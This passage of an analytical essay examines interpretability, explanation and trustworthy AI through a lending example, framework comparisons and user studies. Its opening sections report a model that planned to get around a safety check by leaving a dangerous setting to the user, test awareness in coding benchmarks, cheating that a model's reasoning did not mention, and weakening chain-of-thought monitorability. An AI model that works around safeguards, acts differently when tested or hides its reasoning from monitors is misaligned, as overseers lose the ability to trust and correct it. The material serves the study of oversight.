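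In one case, the summaries and the features seemed to conflict. After a safety check blocked the model from including a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned a way to leave the setting to the user. Features for secrecy and breaking rules were active, though neither appeared in its text, but the verbal summaries suggested that it was treating the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That is plausible, but an assurer who had seen only the features would probably have reported an intention to deceive.

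Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* add a built-in test of such descriptions. One part of the system turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph. If the description leaves out too much, the rebuilt activation will match the original poorly. The method helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, it also found signs of test awareness in a model on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

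A successful reconstruction shows that the paragraph carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence is true. A false detail may not harm the match, and may even improve it if the second part has learned to use that detail as a code for something else. The Opus 4.6 case is more persuasive because the description led the researchers to a cause they could check in the data.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

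Most people who rely on a language model can't see its activations, only the text it writes. Whether an explanation in that text can give the model's real reasons depends first on when the model writes it, because the model produces one token at a time and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token.

If a lender's language model writes "decline" and then gives reasons, the reasons come too late to influence the decision. They are a post-hoc explanation, even though the same model wrote them. They may still be true, because the model can process the application again and may rely on the same facts. But it could also produce the reasons that usually accompany a refusal in its training data, and an applicant would not be able to tell the difference.

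Reasoning written before the answer, often called a chain of thought, can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. For example, a model that writes "0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45" can use the 0.45 when it compares the score with a threshold. The reasoning might still be unfaithful. The model might give the same answer whatever reasoning it writes, or the answer might depend on something the reasoning omits.

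An assurer can test for both problems. The first test is to change the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still declines the applicant after the written score is changed to 0.90, the calculation probably did not affect the decision. The second test is to add an irrelevant line to the input, such as "the branch manager likes this applicant". Suppose the assurer adds this line to 200 applications, and 50 decisions change from decline to approve. If the reasoning mentions the manager in 20 of these 50 cases, the disclosure rate is 40%. Some decisions might have changed by chance, so the assurer would also have to rerun the original applications. A high disclosure rate would show only that the reasoning discloses this kind of influence, and it might still omit others, such as an applicant's surname.

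Despite these problems, many researchers in 2025 considered chains of thought a promising source of evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave. They said the method would miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity to use it might be fragile.

Much of the optimism about chain-of-thought monitoring rested on the assumption that models cannot solve hard problems without writing down the steps that matter. That assumption is now weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying network is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Ordinary progress in training therefore makes the written steps less necessary.

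In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, gives the figures for mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

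These tests measure what a model can do without writing out its working, so they do not show that it leaves out important steps when it is free to write. They do remove a reason to assume that it includes them. That reason was never very strong for the lender, because applying g takes only a sum and a comparison. This is far easier than a six-minute competition problem, so even the earlier models did not need to write down how they judged an applicant.

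Training can make a model's written reasoning more or less useful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document on a small experiment in which training on the reasoning text was followed by more cheating that the text did not mention. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an attempt to make reasoning more useful by rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward needs no human labels or monitoring system. It made reasoning more consistent with output across the experiments, including those on models whose reasoning had earlier become harder to monitor.

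Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If the lender approves half of its applicants, there is one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Reasoning that always ends with "so I will decline" or "so I will approve" removes all of that uncertainty, even if everything before those words is invented. Such consistency helps someone predict what a model will do, but it isn't enough to tell a rejected applicant the true reason for the decision.

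### Which definitions survive

Rudin's standard for an interpretable model still makes sense for language models, but no large one meets it. Her distinction between interpretable models and opaque models explained by a second model is less useful for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second model with its own errors, but steering acts on the original network. A chain of thought also comes from the original network, and may be part of how it reaches its answer.

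NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability works better for language models. A correct circuit represents a model's mechanism, so it contributes to explainability. A letter that tells an applicant what a refusal means contributes to interpretability, and a language model could write a good one without any information about its own mechanism. Under NIST's definitions, an assurer should not count a chain of thought as a description of the mechanism until it has passed tests like those above, even though it reads like one.

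The passive and active properties described by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues leave out internal analysis. The network makes no sense to an observer as it stands, and it does nothing to clarify itself when researchers analyse its internals. A model that writes fluent but false justifications would seem to count as explainable, unless "clarify" requires the account to be true. On Hogenhout's spectrum, the same model would sit at two places, because the developer can study the activations while most customers can read only the text.

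Miller's usage applies to all of these cases because it concerns only how well an observer understands the cause of a decision. But convincing prose can make people sure they understand when they do not, so asking them whether they understand is a poor test. Zhong's proposal to record the source of each claim is the most practical addition. For example, the sentence "We declined you because of your default in March" might come from a justification written after the decision, from reasoning written before it, or from a feature that researchers have tested by steering. An assurer who cannot trace the sentence to its source can still remove the default from the application, run the model several times and see whether the decision changes.

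## Trustworthy AI as a demand on the whole system

Removing a recorded default from a loan application and running the model again can show whether the default affected the decision, but not whether the applicant really defaulted. The accuracy of the record depends on the data the lender buys, whether anyone checks it, and what happens when an applicant complains. Of the three labels, only "trustworthy" covers all of this, because it applies to the model, the organisation that runs it, and the whole deployed system, including its data and the people who use it.

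### A readable model with unreliable records

Suppose the lender uses g and buys its default records from a credit bureau. The bureau sometimes confuses people with the same name, most often in a minority group where a few surnames are very common. Of the lender's 10,000 applicants, 500 belong to this group. Both inside and outside the group, 80% of applicants actually have no recent default. Among applicants without a recent default, the bureau wrongly lists one for 15% of those in the group and 1% of those outside it.

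| | Outside the group | In the group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,500 | 500 |
| No real default | 7,600 | 400 |
| False default on record | 76 | 60 |
| Share of applicants with a false default | 0.8% | 12% |

Model g declines all 136 people with a false default, because nobody with a default on record can score more than 0.45. This affects 12% of applicants in the minority group but only 1.4% of all applicants, a figure that might look acceptable in a report.

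Anyone can read g, but reading it would not reveal this problem, because the formula has no term for surname or group and the software applies the weights correctly. A refusal letter that cites a recent default would accurately explain g's output, even though the applicant had no such default. Repayment figures would not reveal the problem either, because the lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. To find it, an assurer would have to compare a sample of the bureau's records with original documents, separately for each group.

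The lender could solve most of the problem without changing g, by checking the record before declining anyone and giving applicants a quick way to dispute it. The same formula would then be part of a much more trustworthy system.

### The European and US lists

Many accounts of trustworthy AI follow the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent expert group wrote. The first draft drew more than 500 comments. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness includes the system's social environment as well as its technology. The group also set out seven requirements:

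- Human agency and oversight: the system helps people make informed decisions, and people oversee it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and has a fallback plan.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, controls access to it and looks after its quality.
- Transparency: people can trace decisions, get explanations that suit them, and know when they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
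- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and takes the environment into account.
- Accountability: someone is responsible for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress.

Explanation is only part of one requirement here, and the Commission's summary does not mention interpretability. An opaque model with good explanations could therefore satisfy the transparency requirement. The lender with the faulty records would do well on transparency but fail on data governance and fairness. It would also fail on accountability if applicants could not dispute a record.

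The guidelines may not cover this lender at all. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that the guidelines define AI as a system that acts in the physical or digital world. A statistical model that only advises a human does not act in this sense. If a loan officer made the final decision with g's score as advice, g might fall outside the definition, although a false default would do the applicant the same harm. AlgorithmWatch also questions the definition of bias as a prejudice, because statistical predictions can be biased when the relevant features are unevenly spread among groups. NIST avoids this problem by stating that bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate, which would include cases where members of the minority group lose loans even though nobody at the credit bureau dislikes them.

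NIST's list also has seven entries. Three are safety, privacy and fairness (which includes managing harmful bias). The other four are pairs: validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, and explainability and interpretability. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and draws accountability and transparency as a box beside the others because they relate to all of them. It defines explainability and interpretability differently despite pairing them and, unlike the expert group, separates both from transparency. The list has no entry for human oversight or the environment, though NIST mentions human intervention under safety.

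### MITRE's 66 needs

MITRE drew on about 50 earlier documents to build its map, which places "Trustworthy AI" at the centre. Around it are 11 categories: effective, safe, secure, private, equitable, accountable, governable, interpretable, civil, "integrity enabled" and "human empowered". These contain 66 specific needs, including accuracy, workforce development and reducing misinformation.

The total of 66 needs includes repeats. "Transparent" appears in seven categories, with a slightly different meaning in each, and "reliable" appears in three. Without the repeats, about 50 needs remain, only slightly more than the 47 principles that an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues found in 36 documents.

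| | EU expert group | NIST | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main entries | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Shares an entry with interpretability | One of six needs under "interpretable" |
| Interpretability | Absent from the summary | Shares an entry with explainability | A main category |
| Transparency | A main entry | Shares an entry with accountability | A need in seven categories |

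MITRE's definition of "explainable" is stricter than most. The system must be able to describe how or why it produced an output, and the description must capture the process that actually led to it. Being "justifiable" is a separate need, which requires an adequate reason that withstands scrutiny but not necessarily a causal one. For example, "You scored 0.45 and we require 0.50" explains a refusal by g, while "People with recent defaults repay less often" justifies it. If the applicant's record shows a default that never happened, the explanation is still correct but the justification does not apply.

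One of MITRE's aims was to separate terms that other frameworks merge. It found that frameworks define the same terms inconsistently, sometimes circularly, and that no standard scheme exists. A detailed map can help an assurer notice a risk that a shorter list would hide, but it also gives a supplier more needs to choose from when reporting what it meets. The lender could truthfully report that it meets dozens of the 66 needs and leave out "support data integrity and quality", the need that matters most to the applicants with false defaults.

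### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is what makes that attitude appropriate. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that being trustworthy is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining trust. People often trust deceivers and sometimes fail to trust honest people. Similarly, applicants might trust g because its formula is short, without knowing about the bureau's mistakes, and distrust a well-tested network because nobody can read it.

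Reliance is different from both, because it means acting on the expectation that something will do what it is supposed to do, whatever its motives. Ryan borrows an example from Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him while the sanctions last, but they do not trust him. Ryan also distinguishes reliance from trust by how people feel when things go wrong, since they are disappointed when a lift breaks down but feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret.

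### Is "trustworthy AI" a category mistake?

A category mistake applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour Tuesday is. Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy is a mistake of this kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect them to act out of goodwill or out of a commitment for which they are responsible.
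2. AI has no feelings, so it cannot act out of goodwill.
3. AI cannot bear moral responsibility, so it cannot have such a commitment.
4. Therefore, people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.
5. Only something that people can properly trust can be trustworthy, so AI cannot be trustworthy.

The first step is the most controversial. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is just a prediction that someone will do what we expect, and we can trust AI in that sense. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust, since it would allow the female staff to "trust" the sexist employer. The second and third steps are about narrow AI, which does specific tasks. Today's language models are far more general, so anyone who applies the argument to them has to defend these steps again.

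Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations. The expert group had applied "trustworthy" to three things: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical system. Ryan rejects only the first. On eBay, for example, buyers rely on the recommendation algorithm but trust the company to deal with fraud. Ryan worries that calling the technology trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. A car manufacturer could blame a crash on the independent decisions of its self-driving car. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, similarly argued that only humans can be trustworthy, and dismissed "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story.

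Defenders of the term can reply that words often have a narrower meaning when people apply them to machines. Jacovi and colleagues proposed such a meaning in 2021, and it doesn't require the system to have goodwill. On their account, to trust an AI system is to believe that it will keep to a "contract", such as a certain level of accuracy on a certain task. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is able to keep to it, and trust is warranted if it results from that ability.

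Ryan would presumably call this warranted reliance, so the dispute is partly about words. The reply still has a practical advantage, because it makes people state what the system is supposed to do. "Fewer than 2% of applicants in any group are declined because of a false default" is much easier to test than "Our lending system is trustworthy", and the lender in the example would fail that test.

However, a system can keep to a bad contract. A model that reliably declined everyone from a poor district would be trustworthy under a contract that required this. Defenders of the contract view therefore need something like the EU or NIST list to rule out unacceptable contracts.

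They also need to cover the lender's conduct. If its managers learned about the confused surnames and did nothing, they would betray their applicants' trust, while g would work exactly as before. Ryan's distinction fits this case well. An assurer can accept it and still use the word "trustworthy", provided the evidence covers both the system's reliability and the organisation's conduct.

### Adding up the properties

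*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews how researchers measure the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Its main search returned 971 papers, and its core findings draw on 63 publications. Fairness had the most metrics, followed by technical robustness and safety. Privacy and transparency had a handful. The survey found no metrics for human oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being, so a total score built from existing metrics would leave out three of the seven requirements.

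The properties also affect one another. In one study, robustness and fairness improved together. More often, retraining a model to treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, though Kozodoi and colleagues found that credit scoring could become fairer with relatively little loss of profit. The size of a conflict therefore has to be measured for each use.

Even with a good measure of every property, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose an assurer gives these marks out of ten to two lending systems, one that uses g with the faulty records and one that uses f with corrected records:

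| | g, faulty records | f, corrected records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 8 |
| Fairness | 2 | 7 |
| Ease of understanding | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| Average with fairness counted twice | 5.50 | 6.25 |
| Lowest mark | 2 | 3 |

The system with g scores better on the simple average and worse on the other two measures. NIST gives some support for using the lowest mark, since it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But it also accepts that some characteristics matter less in certain settings and that organisations will have to trade them off, so using the lowest mark can't be a strict rule. NIST doesn't assign weights to the characteristics, and it says that analysis can reveal a trade-off but not resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake.

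McCormack and Bendechache want regulators in each sector to help develop metrics and acceptable thresholds, since a medical device and a credit model need different ones. They also describe work on mortgage lending by Lee and Floridi, who scored five algorithms on equality of opportunity and five other measures of fairness and accuracy, then left decision-makers to choose between competing goals. This seems better than a single score because a reader can see what the lender gave up, and the lender has a record to use in defending the choice later.

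### When explanations reveal private data

NIST mentions a possible conflict between interpretability and privacy. The lender could run into it by making its letters more informative. Suppose each letter to a declined applicant includes the number of similar people who defaulted in the past. The number is 9 one month and 10 the next, after the lender has added one more person's record. Anyone who sees both letters and knows whose record was added can tell that this person defaulted.

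Differential privacy, which McCormack and Bendechache list among the available privacy metrics, limits such leaks by adding randomness. A parameter called epsilon (ε) controls the amount. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.72 when ε is 1, but only about 1.11 when ε is 0.1, so at that setting the result reveals very little about any one person.

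For a count like this one, a standard method adds random noise with a typical size of about 1.4/ε. With ε at 1, the noise is about 1.4, and the letter is still roughly right. With ε at 0.1, the noise is about 14, which could turn 9 into 23 or into a negative number. The letter would then protect the new person's privacy but be of no use to the applicant. The same noise would hardly matter if the count were 900. The conflict between privacy and usefulness is worst for explanations about small groups, which often fit an applicant's situation best.

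The privacy guarantee weakens as the lender sends more letters that draw on the same person's record. With 100 such letters, each with an ε of 0.1, the combined ε can reach 10. The probability of a given set of letters could then differ by a factor of about 22,000 depending on whether that record was included. To limit this, the lender would have to add more noise to each letter or give fewer people this kind of explanation.

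An interpretable model can avoid much of this. The formula for g contains only three fitted numbers, so if the lender fitted them to thousands of records, publishing them would normally reveal very little about any one person. But if the lender trained a decision tree with 10,000 leaves on 50,000 records, the average leaf would describe five people, and publishing the default rate in each leaf could expose some of them. Interpretability conflicts more with privacy when the model contains more detail about individuals.

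### Organisations that assess themselves

The expert group tested a draft of its assessment list with volunteers in 2019 and published the final version, ALTAI, in July 2020. Developers and users of AI can complete this checklist for their own systems. According to McCormack and Bendechache, its accountability questions cover whether the company has thought about the other six requirements and documented this. The lender could truthfully answer that it has a process for checking data quality without ever having compared the bureau's mistakes between groups.

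McCormack and Bendechache describe evaluations that ask users how much they trust a system and count the answers towards its transparency or human oversight. These evaluations measure the wrong thing, because a persuasive system could get a high score whether or not it was reliable. For example, applicants who liked g's short formula would raise the lender's score, even if some of them had false defaults on their records.

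McCormack and Bendechache would prefer standard metrics that assessors can calculate by interacting with the system. They think manual assessments, such as certification against an ISO standard, cannot deal with the complexity and unknown risks of AI. Such metrics would be harder to influence with a well-written policy document, though one study they cite warns that developers may game public benchmarks. The metrics would also not detect the lender's main problem. The mistake is already in the record before g receives it, so an assessor who entered every kind of applicant into g would get the right score each time.

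## Whether understanding a system makes it trustworthy

Many researchers who try to make AI systems easier to understand hope this will also make the systems more trustworthy, but they disagree about how the two are related. Some count understanding as a component of trustworthiness, while others see it as a means of achieving trustworthiness or as evidence for it. Critics of explainable AI think the pursuit of understanding competes with trustworthiness, because it takes up effort that could go into testing.

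### Component, means, evidence or rival

NIST and MITRE hold the component view, since both list explainability and interpretability among the requirements for trustworthy AI. On this view, the lender's opaque model f is less trustworthy than it could be, however well it performs. This is a claim about what "trustworthy" means, so no experiment could refute it.

The means view is about cause and effect. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, argues that researchers in interpretability, explanation and verification all want users to be able to trust a system to work in a certain way, and to act accordingly. In one example, an unmanned vehicle has to leave a road network without meeting a pursuer. If the vehicle reports a low chance of escape, its operator should trust its plan less. Like DARPA, Israelsen wants appropriate trust, not simply more of it.

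Paterakis and colleagues also treat explanation as a means to trustworthiness, which they want their "holistic" approach to provide at every stage of an analysis. But they define trustworthiness as a system's ability to be trusted by its user. This definition makes their view too easy to defend, because a false but persuasive letter from the lender would make f more trustworthy.

On the evidence view, understanding a system helps people find out how good it is, but does not improve it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that used a priest's visit to predict a patient's death. Priests often visit because the staff already expect the patient to die, so such a model could be very accurate and still useless as an early warning. Anyone who inspected the model would have a good reason not to use it.

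Afroogh and colleagues disagree that users' trust should be based on explanations. They worry that explanations give organisations a false sense of accountability, which could stop them from developing rigorous ways to verify their systems. They would have qualified experts check the outputs of opaque models instead of trying to explain the models to users. They still want scientists to study how the models work internally.

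These views are partly compatible. An assurer could inspect f for evidence of faults and still think letters of explanation to applicants are a waste of effort. The views conflict over systems that nobody understands but that have passed every test.

### Is understanding necessary?

Clinical testing established that acetaminophen, also called paracetamol, was effective, and doctors have used it safely for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that people could rely on an opaque AI system in the same way, once experts have tested and certified it. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Afroogh and colleagues add that human minds are opaque too, yet we certify doctors as competent without knowing what their neurons do.

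Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from philosophy in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*. Citing Wittgenstein, they argue that a tool needs no justification as long as its use is justified. Test results can justify using f. For example, if experts check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident that f makes serious mistakes in fewer than about one decision in 1,000.

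This is a good argument against the claim that people must always understand a system before relying on it. But AI systems differ from drugs in ways that limit how far the argument applies to them.

A drug trial tests a stable product on a defined population. An acetaminophen tablet will contain the same molecule next year, whereas the lender may retrain f every month, and a recession may bring in applicants unlike those in the test. The lender could repeat the test after every update and monitor the results, much as regulators monitor drugs after approval. But monitoring reveals a new kind of mistake only after it has happened, while someone who understands a model can sometimes predict it. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had learned to detect hospital workflow patterns rather than the disease. Knowing this would have warned a hospital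 that such a model could pass every test there and fail at another hospital with different routines.

People affected by a decision may also be owed reasons, which a test result does not give them. If f is wrong about 3% of applicants, a declined applicant doesn't know whether they are one of the 3%. Afroogh and colleagues claim that a system that was always right would need no explanations in practice. I disagree, because even an applicant who was correctly declined could reasonably want to know what to change before applying again. Applicants also don't choose f but are harmed by its mistakes, whereas patients usually take a drug for their own benefit and can refuse it. Giving reasons does not require an interpretable model. A true statement about what would have led to approval may be enough.

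Another question is what the tests should measure. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments from both sides of the medical debate, and quotes one that any preference for less accurate models puts patients at risk. A rebuttal is that accuracy does not guarantee better health, partly because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, so the fair equivalent for AI would be to test doctors and the model together. This reply shows that testing a model alone is not enough, though not that understanding is necessary.

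### Is understanding sufficient?

People can fully understand a system and still be harmed by it. Suppose a lender raises each customer's interest rate by half a percentage point for every year in which they did not compare offers from other lenders. The rule is easy to understand and the software applies it correctly, but it charges the most to the people least likely to notice. Publishing the rule would help customers object to it, but if only the lender's managers understand it, their understanding makes it easier to exploit.

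Mattioli and colleagues quote a proposal that explanations could lead to trustworthy AI if the user understands the model's true reasoning and this reasoning matches the user's prior idea of agreeable reasoning. The second condition depends too much on the user. A prejudiced loan officer might agree with a model's reasoning for rejecting everyone from a certain district. Mattioli and colleagues themselves conclude that explainability does not imply trustworthiness, and warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair system look fair.

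A defender of the means view could accept all this and still argue that understanding usually helps, because people who understand a system are better at noticing its mistakes. Researchers have tested this claim in studies with users.

### Trust and reliance in experiments

Many studies of explanations measure how much people trust a system. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, questions the common assumption that explanations increase trust, because earlier research found that this depends on the context. But even a strong link between explanations and trust would not show that the trust was deserved. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

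Measuring what people do is more informative. Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting an output that is right. A good explanation should reduce one of these without increasing the other. If people accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, the explanation has persuaded them without helping them judge which outputs are right.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

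*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

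The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments but not for small ones with many bathrooms. For an invented test case with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 350 square feet, it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $350,000 for the floor area.

Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

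More surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula made smaller corrections to the model's inflated price for an unusual three-bathroom apartment than people who saw only the prediction. The effect was fairly small, at about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistics. It did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

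Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

The researchers could see from the formula that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the test cases. Finding such cases for an opaque model would have been harder. But the formula distracted people who were trying to price an apartment. The experiment therefore supports the evidence view of understanding and counts against the means view.

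The participants were online workers who saw at most a few dozen apartments. A credit analyst who has used g for years might notice an unusual applicant more easily, so we can't conclude that transparent models generally make experts worse at their jobs.

### Explanations and team accuracy

Earlier studies often found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) gives an example in which people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and people helped by the AI with 74.6%, so using the AI alone would have been most accurate. In such a study, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

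Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted words or a short argument by an expert.

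On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, higher than either alone. Those who also saw the words that most influenced the answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on any of the tasks, even when an expert had written them.

This average doesn't show that explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

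Some simple arithmetic shows how overreliance can grow without affecting average accuracy. Suppose the AI is right about 84% of reviews, and people accept 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one, so their accuracy is

0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 89.4%.

Now suppose an explanation persuades them to accept 97% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is

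0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 89.5%.

With the explanation, people follow a quarter more of the AI's mistakes, yet their overall accuracy is slightly higher. If those mistakes are especially harmful, the explanation has made the outcome worse. An assurer should therefore check how people perform when the system is wrong, as well as how they perform overall.

### Clinicians shown biased predictions

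In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 457 people with relevant training: hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

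Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
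| No AI | 73.0% | Baseline |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians using the biased model did 2.3 points better with explanations than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore gives no good evidence that explanations made the bias more harmful, and it leaves open whether they helped a little. Afroogh and colleagues report only the last row, which could give the impression that explanations caused the drop of 9.1 points.

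The result is still disappointing because the researchers had made the bias easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases patients did not have.

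Perhaps clinicians did not know how to interpret the highlighted bones. An explanation that highlights something seemingly irrelevant could mean that the model is wrong, that the explanation method is faulty, or that the model has found a sign doctors usually miss. The participants were also answering a web survey and might have been more careful with real patients.

Explanations do not seem to add much when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw maps of the areas that influenced the AI. The last increase was not significant. The surgeons worked through the conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

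### Explanations from language models

Highlighted areas of an image leave the user to work out why they matter. Language models can provide an argument in words, which should be easier for a doctor to assess. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice:

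- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the benefit of seeing the reasoning could be tiny or large. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those who worked without AI.

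This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but the groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the diagnoses right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one patient in 20. The advantage of the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant among only the patients for whom all three kinds of advice were equally correct. That comparison used fewer patients and left out some for whom the advice probably mattered most, so it does not show that the reasoning was useless.

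Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's mistakes. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time if it came with little or no explanation. When GPT-4 gave a list of five diagnoses, they followed its first choice 80.0% of the time. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format, but they suggest that the format of an explanation can strongly affect overreliance.

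A system that answers follow-up questions might do better, since users can ask about whatever they doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested such an assistant and found an increase in overreliance, which could be partly due to users' greater understanding and trust, and their sense that the explanations were useful. People with a better objective understanding of the features the AI used also performed better with its help, though they relied on it more. These are correlations, so more capable people may simply have understood more and performed better. Still, the findings give assurers a reason to test what users understand as well as ask how satisfied they are.

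### When explanations reduce overreliance

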